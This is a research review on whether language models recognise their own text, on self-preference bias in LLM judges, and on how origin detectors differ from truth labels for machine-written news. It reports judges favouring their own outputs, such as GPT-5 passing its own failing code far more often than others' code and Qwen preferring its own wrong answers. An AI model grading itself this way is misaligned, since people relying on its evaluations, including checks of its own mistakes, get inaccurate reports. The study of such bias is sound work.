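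In one test, each model had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten models. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, although these families had written only 40% of the texts. Only five models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did for a long one.

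In the other test, the models answered yes or no when asked if they had written a text. Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. No model did better than that, and average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones.

DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok answered "no" for almost every text. GLM answered "yes" for nearly half of them. One model was right on only 11.4% of the long texts, so it must have answered "yes" for nearly all of them. Telling the models that each text was written by one of the ten made little difference.

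Some of the models' written reasoning suggests causes other than an inability to tell the texts apart. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. In another, it ruled out "gpt-5" as the author because that model "isn't released yet". A model's training text mostly comes from before its release, so it may contain little or no mention of the model's name. Bai and colleagues also found that models described GPT and Claude as especially advanced and associated good writing with them.

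These results show that the models' answers were useless for identifying the author, but the probabilities behind those answers may still have contained some information about it. A model that nearly always answers "no" may give "yes" a higher probability for its own texts than for other texts. Detecting this would require computing the AUROC of those probabilities.

Other studies conflict, perhaps because their tests differ. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could pick out its own text 73.5% of the time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts their work with a study by Davidson and colleagues, in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one they considered best, regardless of who wrote it. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by St. Amand and colleagues of up to 21 models, in which measured self-recognition varied with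 the test format, conversation structure and subject.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Researchers can look for self-recognition without relying on a model's answers. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain open models were about the next word as they read different texts. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every possible next word and p is the word's probability. For the four-word model's continuation of "So long and thanks for", it is 1.21. With probabilities of .97, .01, .01 and .01, it would be only 0.17. Entropy is highest when every word is equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. Unlike perplexity, it doesn't depend on which word actually comes next in the text.

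Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. The answers appeared where the reading model's own replies normally go in a conversation. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. One model writing very predictable text can't alone explain this, since the other four would then have had their lowest entropy on that text too.

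The effect was absent in models with about two billion parameters, but those with about 70 billion showed a gap of between 0.1 and 0.4. G. and Lindsey also report a much larger gap for Llama-3.1-70B, which had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. But web text differs from chat replies in subject, style and format as well as authorship, so the smaller gap is the better measure of self-recognition.

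The effect appears only after a developer trains a model to be a chatbot. G. and Lindsey tested copies of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. The copy that had learned only to predict text had essentially the same entropy on its own text as on other text. After training on example replies, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only where a chatbot's reply would normally appear. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the gap appeared wherever the text was placed, and further training on tasks with checkable answers widened it.

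A model stays more certain when it reads its own text, and part of the cause seems to be that this text contains fewer words that surprise it. G. and Lindsey kept a text fixed, added one of several possible next words and measured the entropy of the model's prediction at the following position. The more surprising the added word was to the model, the higher the entropy. They also found a pattern in the model's internal computations that represents surprise, and directly changing this pattern raised or lowered the entropy. They don't think surprise is the whole explanation.

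### The assistant persona

Developers train chatbots to reply as a helpful assistant, but users can tell them to write as a pirate or a scientist. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B read text that it had written in various personas. The model's entropy was lower when it read in the same persona it had written in, and lowest when it both wrote and read as the default assistant.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested whether the persona also affects the model's answers about authorship. G. had Llama-3.1-70B write one-sentence summaries of news articles, then asked it who had written each summary in a set that included some by humans. As the default assistant, it gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for the human ones.

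Despite these figures, Llama's answers didn't reliably single out its own writing, though it was good at rejecting human text. It gave similarly high probabilities to summaries by its own base model, the version from before chatbot training, and to chatbot-style text that it hadn't generated. G. suggests that Llama treats such text as something it could have produced.

It also rejected some of its own text. The probability of "Me" was 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. Across 22 personas, the probability fell as the persona's writing became less predictable to the default assistant (correlation −0.81).

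Llama's answers changed when G. told it to judge authorship as another character. As a pirate, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.97 for text it had written as a dragon, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's text. For unusual characters like these, the answers depended more on how far the character beat the default assistant at predicting the text than on how well the character predicted it. G. tried 22 other personas in place of the default assistant, and none worked as well overall. The evidence is a set of correlations in a single model, so it doesn't prove that Llama makes this comparison internally.

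Someone who wants a convincing fake review will probably tell the model to write as a customer. If the review sounds very unlike an assistant, the model may later answer that it didn't write it.

### How a model can have the signal and give the wrong answer

Lower entropy while reading its own text won't make a model more likely to answer "yes" when asked if it wrote the text, unless it has learned to associate lower entropy with its own writing. Chatbot training may also push it towards "no", for example by teaching it to avoid claims it can't support.

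Llama's answers can't have depended on low entropy alone. The model had very low entropy on text it had memorised, such as the US Declaration of Independence, but it correctly gave "Me" a probability near zero.

G. and Lindsey tested the connection more directly. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", but began its reply themselves with the words "Haggis is". Llama continued from there and then had to report whether someone else had written the opening. In the five subjects where it detected such openings reliably, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the answer that someone else had.

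As a model reads, it stores numbers for each word and uses them later in the conversation. G. and Lindsey then replaced Llama's numbers for the original request with those for a request to describe haggis. The opening now fitted the stored request, and Llama stopped reporting that someone else had written it. This worked even when they made the change after Llama had finished the reply, just before it gave its verdict.

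Finally, they split the effect of the change into two parts, one involving the internal representations of surprise and entropy and the other involving everything else. The first part left Llama's verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect. Llama's stated answer therefore came from comparing the request with the reply and did not use the signal that lowers its entropy on its own text.

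*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a check in which a model compares what it was going to write with what appears in its reply, and suggests that self-recognition might work this way. This check can't help with a review pasted into a new conversation, where the model would have to rely on the text's style or on how predictable its words are.

A researcher who can run the model could measure the entropy directly instead of asking the model whether it wrote the text. One low reading wouldn't be enough to show that it did, since entropy also depends on the subject and on whether the model has memorised the text. Comparing readings from several models and testing the method on texts of known origin would be safer. A developer could also train the model to answer more accurately. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Panickssery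 and colleagues found that models became very good at recognising their own text after fine-tuning on the task.

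## Why models rate their own writing higher

Developers use language models to label text by quality as well as origin, for example to score rival chatbots' answers or to choose which answers to train on. Researchers call a model that rates quality a judge. Some judges rate their own text above other text, which is called self-preference. A judge can do this without recognising the text as its own.

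### Measuring the bias

In the usual test, a researcher shows the judge two answers to the same request, one of which the judge wrote, and asks whether A or B is better. The researcher doesn't tell the judge who wrote them. A program turns the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" into a score between 0 and 1, as it does for "yes" and "no" when the question is where a text came from.

Judges often favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt, so the researcher repeats the comparison with the order swapped and averages the two scores. If a judge gives its own kettle review 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6.

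A score of 0.6 doesn't show bias, because the judge's review may really be better. The researcher also needs people to compare the same pairs. Then

bias = share of pairs where the judge prefers its own text − share where people prefer it.

If the judge prefers its own text in 70 pairs out of 100 and people prefer it in 55, the bias is 0.15.

This measure can miss errors that cancel out. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

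bias = P(judge prefers its own, given that people do) − P(judge prefers the other, given that people do).

One study tested eight models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 had the largest bias toward its own writing.

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
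| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they didn't, a bias of 0.520. The first formula gives a bias of only 0.023, because GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs and people preferred it in 1,960. The 160 pairs in which GPT-4 preferred its own answer and people didn't hardly change the total, because people preferred GPT-4's answer so often.

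The larger figure could also be misleading. A judge that nearly always picks the stronger chatbot's answer, whichever chatbot that is, will agree with people when that chatbot wins and disagree when it loses. To rule this out, the researcher would have to give the same pairs of answers to an unrelated judge.

### The experiment with news summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human summaries. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also summarised every article. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model. They asked it in one prompt which summary was better, and in a separate prompt which one it had written.

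All three models picked out their own summaries more than half the time, and GPT-4 was the most accurate. They also preferred their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, but they still found a sign of bias. If two models judged by the same standard, their scores for their own summaries against the other's should add up to 1: if GPT-4 gave its own 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own 0.3. For every pair of models, the total was more than 1, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary.

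The researchers then changed how well the models could recognise their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, with the correct author as the answer, and tested them on the other 500. Both models became more than 90% accurate. Their preference for their own summaries changed too, although the training did not involve judging quality. Across the fine-tuned versions, preference rose linearly with recognition. Training on one news collection had a similar effect on the other.

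To check whether fine-tuning had strengthened the preference for some reason unrelated to self-recognition, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on different tasks. Some learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. Others learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These copies showed the same linear relationship between preferring their own text and being able to recognise it.

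In a final test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. With the labels swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the XSUM summary that carried their own label, even though another source had written it. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, and none for Llama 2 on either collection.

### What the causal claim lacks

Panickssery and colleagues present this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference, and say that their experiments can't fully establish it. They had no human ratings, so they couldn't tell how much of the preference was due to the preferred summaries being better. A habit of choosing by position could also affect both the recognition and preference scores. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed, and a model that chooses by position averages about 0.5 on both questions.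 Any training that weakens this habit lets both scores move away from 0.5. That could explain part of the linear relationship between the scores, but not why they moved in the same direction.

A model's preference might also cause its apparent self-recognition, if a model asked which summary it wrote simply names the one it likes better. Panickssery and colleagues tested one version of this idea and found that fine-tuning hadn't made the models write better, since judges gave the fine-tuned models' new summaries an average of 0.46 against the original models' summaries. But a model could still claim the better summary as its own, as Davidson and colleagues observed in their study of self-recognition.

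The swapped labels come closest to a causal test, because the researchers changed only the stated author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove writing style as a factor, they had each model choose 20 items for a story from the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Each model did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality and three other qualities.

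Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The average gap then shrank to 0.003 points.

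They then took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labeled each one either "your own selection" or "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had actually made the selection. Neither label named a model, so a particular model's reputation can't explain the difference.

Recognition can cause self-preference only if a judge identifies a text as its own and rates it higher for that reason. The experiment by Chae and colleagues shows that telling a judge a text is its own can lead it to rate the text higher. When the text is unlabelled, the judge has to identify it without help, and the ten models that Bai and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when they had to name a text's author.

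### A preference for familiar text

A model could favor its own text without recognizing it if judge models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so it would score higher, as would similar text by anyone else.

Wataoka and colleagues tested this on the six open models among their judges. They computed the judge's perplexity for both answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. Most of the judges clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six judges, preferences were much the same in both sets when the difference in perplexity was equal, so authorship seemed to have little additional effect.

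Researchers couldn't test GPT-4 this way because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. The evidence for the familiarity explanation therefore comes from weaker models and excludes GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. Later tests on several Llama models found the same preference for low perplexity, but only in answers by other models.

### Deserved and harmful preference

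The simplest explanation is that some models really do write better answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with questions that have checkable answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. To separate deserved from harmful preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct and computed two figures:

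deserved share = pairs where the judge prefers its own correct answer / all pairs where it prefers its own answer

harmful rate = pairs where the judge prefers its own wrong answer / all pairs where its own answer is wrong.

Models that were better at solving the problems preferred their own answers more often, and these preferences were mostly justified. On the mathematics problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's preferences for its own answers were justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

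Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs the judge's answer is right in 960 and wrong in 40. If it prefers its own answer in 940 of the first group and 34 of the second, about 96.5% of those preferences are deserved (940 of 974), but its harmful rate is 85% (34 of 40). A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will miss this. The errors matter most when someone uses a model to find its own mistakes.

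### Separating bias from hard questions

A high harmful rate still doesn't prove that a judge favours itself. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They had the judge compare its own inferior answer with a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

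excess preference = score of the judge's own inferior answer − score of the other model's inferior answer.

On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average score of 62.0%, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers. Most of its apparent self-preference therefore came from a general failure to spot wrong answers, but a substantial part, the 19.3-point difference, did not.

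Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 comparisons in replications of four earlier studies. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some larger models still showed a clear bias. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, exceeded the control by 23.3 points on the factual questions.

The original finding did worst on the news summaries from 2024, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than they gave other models' inferior summaries. This is a serious problem for the finding, but GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on its judgments. The control also treats two answers as comparable because both are worse than a third, even though one may be much worse than the other.

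### Tests with pass-or-fail criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a bias that is harder to explain away. Instead of choosing between answers, their 12 judges decided whether each answer met specific criteria. Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of requests with instructions such as "no commas", and others were the tests for programming tasks in LiveCodeBench. Software can check both kinds. The researchers counted how often a judge passed an answer that had actually failed, and computed

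bias ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, at 97%, so it rarely passed incorrect code from other models. That rate is the ratio's denominator, so a low rate makes the ratio large.

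GPT-5's mistakes might also be subtler than other models'. Pombal and colleagues checked this by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and a particular rival had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the rival's. On IFEval the ratio was 1.5, but there were so few errors that the true value could have been below 1.

The same study compared recognition with familiarity. Nine open models labelled each answer as their own or not, and the researchers calculated the ratio separately for the answers the models recognised and those they didn't, and again for the quarter of answers least surprising to each judge. For HealthBench, the third set of tasks, which consists of medical conversations, the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the reference.

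| Task | Own answers recognised | Own answers not recognised | Answers with lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.03 |

On the programming tests, the judges favoured their own code only when they recognised it. They also favoured it over other code of similarly low perplexity, so familiarity can't fully explain the bias there. They showed little bias on the other two tasks. The link between recognition and bias is still only a correlation, because a judge that mistakes faulty code for good code may be more willing to claim it as its own. GPT-5, the most biased judge, wasn't among the nine.

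A model may also approve its own code because it misreads the programming task the same way when writing and when judging. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this in their own tests by using only control answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were consistent with their main ones, so agreement on the wrong answer doesn't seem to explain the excess they found. Nobody has shown whether it explains GPT-5's excess.

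### A shared taste for machine writing

Models may also prefer machine writing in general. If so, a study that compares a model's text only with human text would find self-preference even if the model rated other models' text just as highly.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models judge pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. In each pair, a person and a model had described the same item, and the judge chose between them in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice, with machine descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine description.

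| Generator | Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | product | 36 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | paper | 61 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | film | 58 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | product | 29 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | paper | 49 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | film | 57 | 56 |

The gap was largest for products, where people mostly preferred the human descriptions and models mostly preferred the machine ones. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues point out in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that shops often hire professionals to write product descriptions, so careless human writing is an unlikely explanation. Only six human assistants judged each kind of item, which makes the comparison with people less secure. The film results are also harder to interpret, because the models wrote from only a title and year and may have described different parts of the plot.

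All five models both generated and judged text, so the data can also show whether each had an extra preference for its own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) compared the average share for models judging their own text with the average for other judge-generator pairs. For products, these were 78.8% and 77.5%, a difference of 1.3 points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could be due to chance.

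The data were enough to detect a true preference of five percentage points 97% of the time, but a preference of two or three points could easily have been missed. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The calculation uses public data, so anyone can repeat it, but it covers only models released by 2024.

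A shared taste would also explain why Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest self-preference when models compared their own summaries with human ones. The taste may be stronger within model families. Żatuchin's *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though they never scored their own text.

### Reducing the bias in a judge

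The easiest precaution is to remove any mention of who wrote the text, since authorship labels alone can change the scores. Scoring answers separately also helps. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored one answer or checked it against criteria.

If style is part of the problem, a researcher can have one model rewrite all the answers in the same style before the judge scores them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested changes in style, and Żatuchin reports that these changes cut self-preference by a third to a half. If the rewriting also changes the content, the judge will score the rewriter's work.

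A researcher can also avoid having a model judge itself. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging, but warns that some bias may remain because different families train on overlapping text.

Another option is a majority vote among judges from different model families. On the programming tests, a panel of five reduced the bias ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families on the panel. Some bias remained, partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

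Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after controlling for hard questions, including more self-preference in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval.

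A panel of models can't correct a bias that all its members share. If the researcher with 10,000 reviews wanted to know whether the machine-written ones were more helpful, people would have to rate a sample of both kinds. The researcher could then measure how far the judge's scores differed from people's for each kind and adjust the judge's remaining scores. The researcher would need to know which reviews in the sample were machine-written, because the correction is different for human and machine text.

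### Liking a text and mistaking its origin

A quality label doesn't determine an origin label, so self-preference isn't evidence that a model will mistake its own text for human writing.

Two of the explanations for self-preference even suggest that its causes could help with detection. If a model prefers a text because it recognises its own writing, it has the information it needs to label the text "machine". If it prefers the text because of its low perplexity, a detector that uses the same model's perplexity will also tend to label the text "machine".

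The effect of perceived quality on labelling is harder to predict. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 treated coherence as a sign of a human author, and a model that does this might label the texts it rates highly "human". But Bai and colleagues found that models associated good writing with GPT and Claude, which would make the label "machine" more likely.

A researcher could test whether a model's quality scores and origin labels are connected by asking for each, in separate conversations, about texts of known origin that people have also rated for quality. If self-preference leads to false negatives, then among machine texts that people rate equally, the model should more often label the ones it scores highest as "human". The researcher could then reword some texts to raise the model's quality score and see whether the origin label changes.

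The closest evidence comes from Panickssery and colleagues and from Pombal and colleagues, who asked models to judge the quality of texts and to say whether they had written them. Where they found a link, models tended to give higher ratings to texts they correctly claimed as their own. Neither team asked the models whether a person or a machine had written the texts, and Laurito and colleagues didn't test whether models could recognize authorship. These studies therefore give no direct evidence that liking a machine-written text makes a model more likely to label it "human".

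## Model labels for whether machine-written news is true

Grover's detector of "neural fake news" labels only an article's origin, meaning whether a person or a machine wrote it, although most people would expect it to label whether the article is true. The table gives an example article for each combination of origin and truth, all about a town council that has voted to keep its library open.

| | True | False |
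|---|---|---|
| Human-written | A reporter attends the meeting and writes that the library will stay open. | A resident makes up a story that the library will close. |
| Machine-written | A newspaper has a model turn the minutes into a report that the library will stay open. | A campaigner has a model write a report that the library will close. |

Grover's detector separates machine-written articles from human-written ones, but removing fake news requires separating false articles from true ones. Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles. People wrote 600 true ones and 100 false ones, and models wrote 200 true ones and 100 false ones. A perfect origin detector flags the 300 machine-written articles. If the site treats these flags as truth labels, it removes 200 true articles and keeps 100 of the 200 false ones.

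Even when asked for misleading text, a model may not write anything false. For *Beyond Belief* (2026), researchers asked models to write misleading items about recent events, and two annotators checked 150 of them. They found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false.

Some studies now have human readers judge an article's origin and its truth separately. For *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell machine-written articles from human ones. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers correctly judged the origin of true machine-written articles 44.6% of the time and their truth 65.8% of the time. For false machine-written articles, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%.

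### Style and truth in machine-written text

Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether style can distinguish machine-written text that is true from machine-written text that is false. They took CNN articles with questions about their content and had Grover add a one-sentence answer to each. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false by hand. They fine-tuned the largest Grover detector on these labels.

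The Grover detector, trained to label answers as true or false, was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common label. Part of this gain came from length, since a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. A simple classifier that used only length was right 56% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the detector to tell Grover's single-sentence answers from human ones, it was right 83% of the time.

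In another test, a program removed one "no" or "not" from a New York Times article and inserted one elsewhere, at a point where GPT-2 rated it as likely. The classifier labelled 53% of the articles correctly, close to guessing. With ten changes per article, it reached 65%. Some of the "false" labels were doubtful, because the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles that human participants took for real.

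Schuster and colleagues argue that people write differently when they lie, but that a model's style is the same whether its text is true or false. Their first test was almost guaranteed to show no change in the model's style, because the same kind of prompt produced both the true and the false answers, and the researchers sorted them afterwards. A model prompted to write an alarming false story might well use a different style.

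### Classifiers that learn the wrong rule

In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to label news as true or false, using true and false articles written by people and false articles written by ChatGPT. They also tested the classifiers on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table gives the percentage of each kind of article that four of the ten classifiers labelled correctly on GossipCop++, a collection of mostly celebrity news. DeBERTa and ALBERT are later models similar to BERT.

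| Classifier (large version) | Human, true | Human, false | Machine, false | Machine, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.9 | 78.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 52.6 |
| DeBERTa | 92.6 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 |
| ALBERT | 93.0 | 56.4 | 98.5 | 58.0 |

The classifiers caught nearly all the false machine-written articles but also marked many true ones as false. They missed between a fifth and almost half of the false human-written articles.

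A classifier that judges truth only by style can make both errors. The study's smaller collection, PolitiFact++, has 194 true human-written articles, 97 false human-written ones and 97 false machine-written ones. A classifier could label all machine writing "false" and all human writing "true" and be right on 291 of the 388 articles, or 75%. Its only mistakes in the collection would be marking the false human-written articles true, but it would also mark any true machine-written article from elsewhere false. Real classifiers use other clues as well, so their errors are less extreme. A classifier can learn this rule even if all the training labels are correct, because the collection has no true machine-written articles to contradict it.

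Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*, compared eight models on health news in which every true article was human-written. The most accurate, a classifier that uses an article's emotional tone, was right 84.2% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5, which had no training for the task, was right 59.2% of the time. The models did better when the researchers left out the human-written fakes. The researchers suggest that machine-written fakes resemble genuine news more closely than human-written fakes do, so a model trained on both kinds of fake is more likely to confuse fake and genuine news. A simpler explanation is that, without the human-written fakes, every false article was machine-written, so a model could get a perfect score just by telling machine-written articles from human-written ones.

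### Adding true machine-written news

Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true news, added these articles to the training set, which had lacked true machine-written news, and retrained the classifiers. On GossipCop++, the large RoBERTa's accuracy on true machine-written articles rose from 24.2% to 90.7%, and all ten classifiers reached at least 89%. They also detected 6 to 13 percentage points more of the false human-written articles, as one would expect if they relied less on style. The only decline was on PolitiFact++, where the smaller RoBERTa detected three points fewer.

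These gains may not carry over to text from other generators, because ChatGPT wrote the machine articles for both training and testing. ChatGPT also made the true articles by paraphrasing existing ones and the false articles by inventing stories from a headline and short description, so a classifier might have learned another shortcut, telling paraphrase from invention. Having the same model paraphrase both true and false articles would remove this difference.

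The before-and-after comparison also leaves out false machine-written articles, so it is unclear how the remedy affects accuracy on them. Su and colleagues did measure this effect for a different remedy, in which they took a much simpler classifier and removed features that distinguish machine writing from human writing. The classifier then caught 53.9% of the false human-written articles, up from 47.3%, but its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 86.5% on false machine-written articles and from 77.1% to 71.5% on true human-written ones.

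### Asking a model for a truth label

A chatbot can label an article true or false without training on labelled news. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) had ChatGPT produce three new versions of each false article written by a person: a paraphrase, a rewrite in a more convincing style, and a full story expanded from the opening sentences. The table gives the percentage that GPT-4 recognised as false.

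| Subject | Human original | Paraphrased | Made more convincing | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 48.6 | 41.7 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| COVID-19 | 52.7 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 27.5 |
| Celebrities | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

GPT-4 missed more of the machine-written versions than of the originals on politics and COVID-19, and it missed nearly every article about celebrities. It did better when asked to reason first, recognising 62.6% of the political originals and 53.6% of the more convincing machine-written versions. Ten human readers also recognised more of the political originals (40.7%) than of the convincing versions (24.2%).

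These results seem to contradict those of Su and colleagues, whose classifiers caught machine-written fakes more easily, probably because they were trained on thousands of machine-written articles, all labelled false. GPT-4 had no such examples, and the instructions for the convincing versions asked for a "serious, calm and informative" style, which GPT-4 may have treated as a sign of reliable reporting. The results for the expanded versions are harder to interpret, because ChatGPT was given only the opening of each article and may have left out some of its false claims.

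Chen and Shu tested only false articles, so their figures can't show how often GPT-4 would mark a true one false.

A model might also be worse at checking its own stories than another model's, for example if whatever led it to write a wrong detail also leads it to accept that detail. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two models, GPT-4o and GLM-4, write about 90 news stories, each containing errors. GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict on 9 of its own 47 stories and 2 of GLM-4's 45. GLM-4 was wrong on 10 of its own 45 and 8 of GPT-4o's 47.

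Comparing GPT-4o and GLM-4 on the same stories weakens the case that models are especially bad at labelling their own text. Both made almost the same number of mistakes on GPT-4o's stories, so those stories may have been harder to label. GLM-4 did much worse than GPT-4o on GLM-4's stories, but there were few stories and only two labellers. When the researchers split the stories into individual claims, both models again made more mistakes on their own text.

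### More recent labellers

In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) tested four newer models, without web search, on true articles from GossipCop, the collection behind GossipCop++. Lai also had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles in the style of hard news, which covers subjects such as politics and crime. The table shows how often each model marked a true article fake.

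| Labeller | Entertainment news | Hard news | 50 originals | Same 50, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0 | 1 |

Machine rewriting did far less harm here than in the 2023 tests of trained classifiers. GPT-5.2 changed its label on nine articles, seven of them from real to fake. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so the increase from 11 to 16 articles labeled fake is weak evidence of a bias against machine text. The rewrites were also about 40% shorter, and the lost detail may have made some stories less believable.

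Claude and Gemini rarely marked true articles fake, but that alone doesn't make them accurate. Lai also tested DeepSeek on 347 false entertainment articles, and it marked only 51% of them fake. When Lai repeated the request for the 249 true entertainment articles that DeepSeek had marked fake, DeepSeek changed its answer on 94.

In a sample of true articles that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 marked fake, the reason the models gave most often was that claims about private life are hard to verify. Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected about half of its repeated mistakes, but similar instructions barely helped GPT-5.2.

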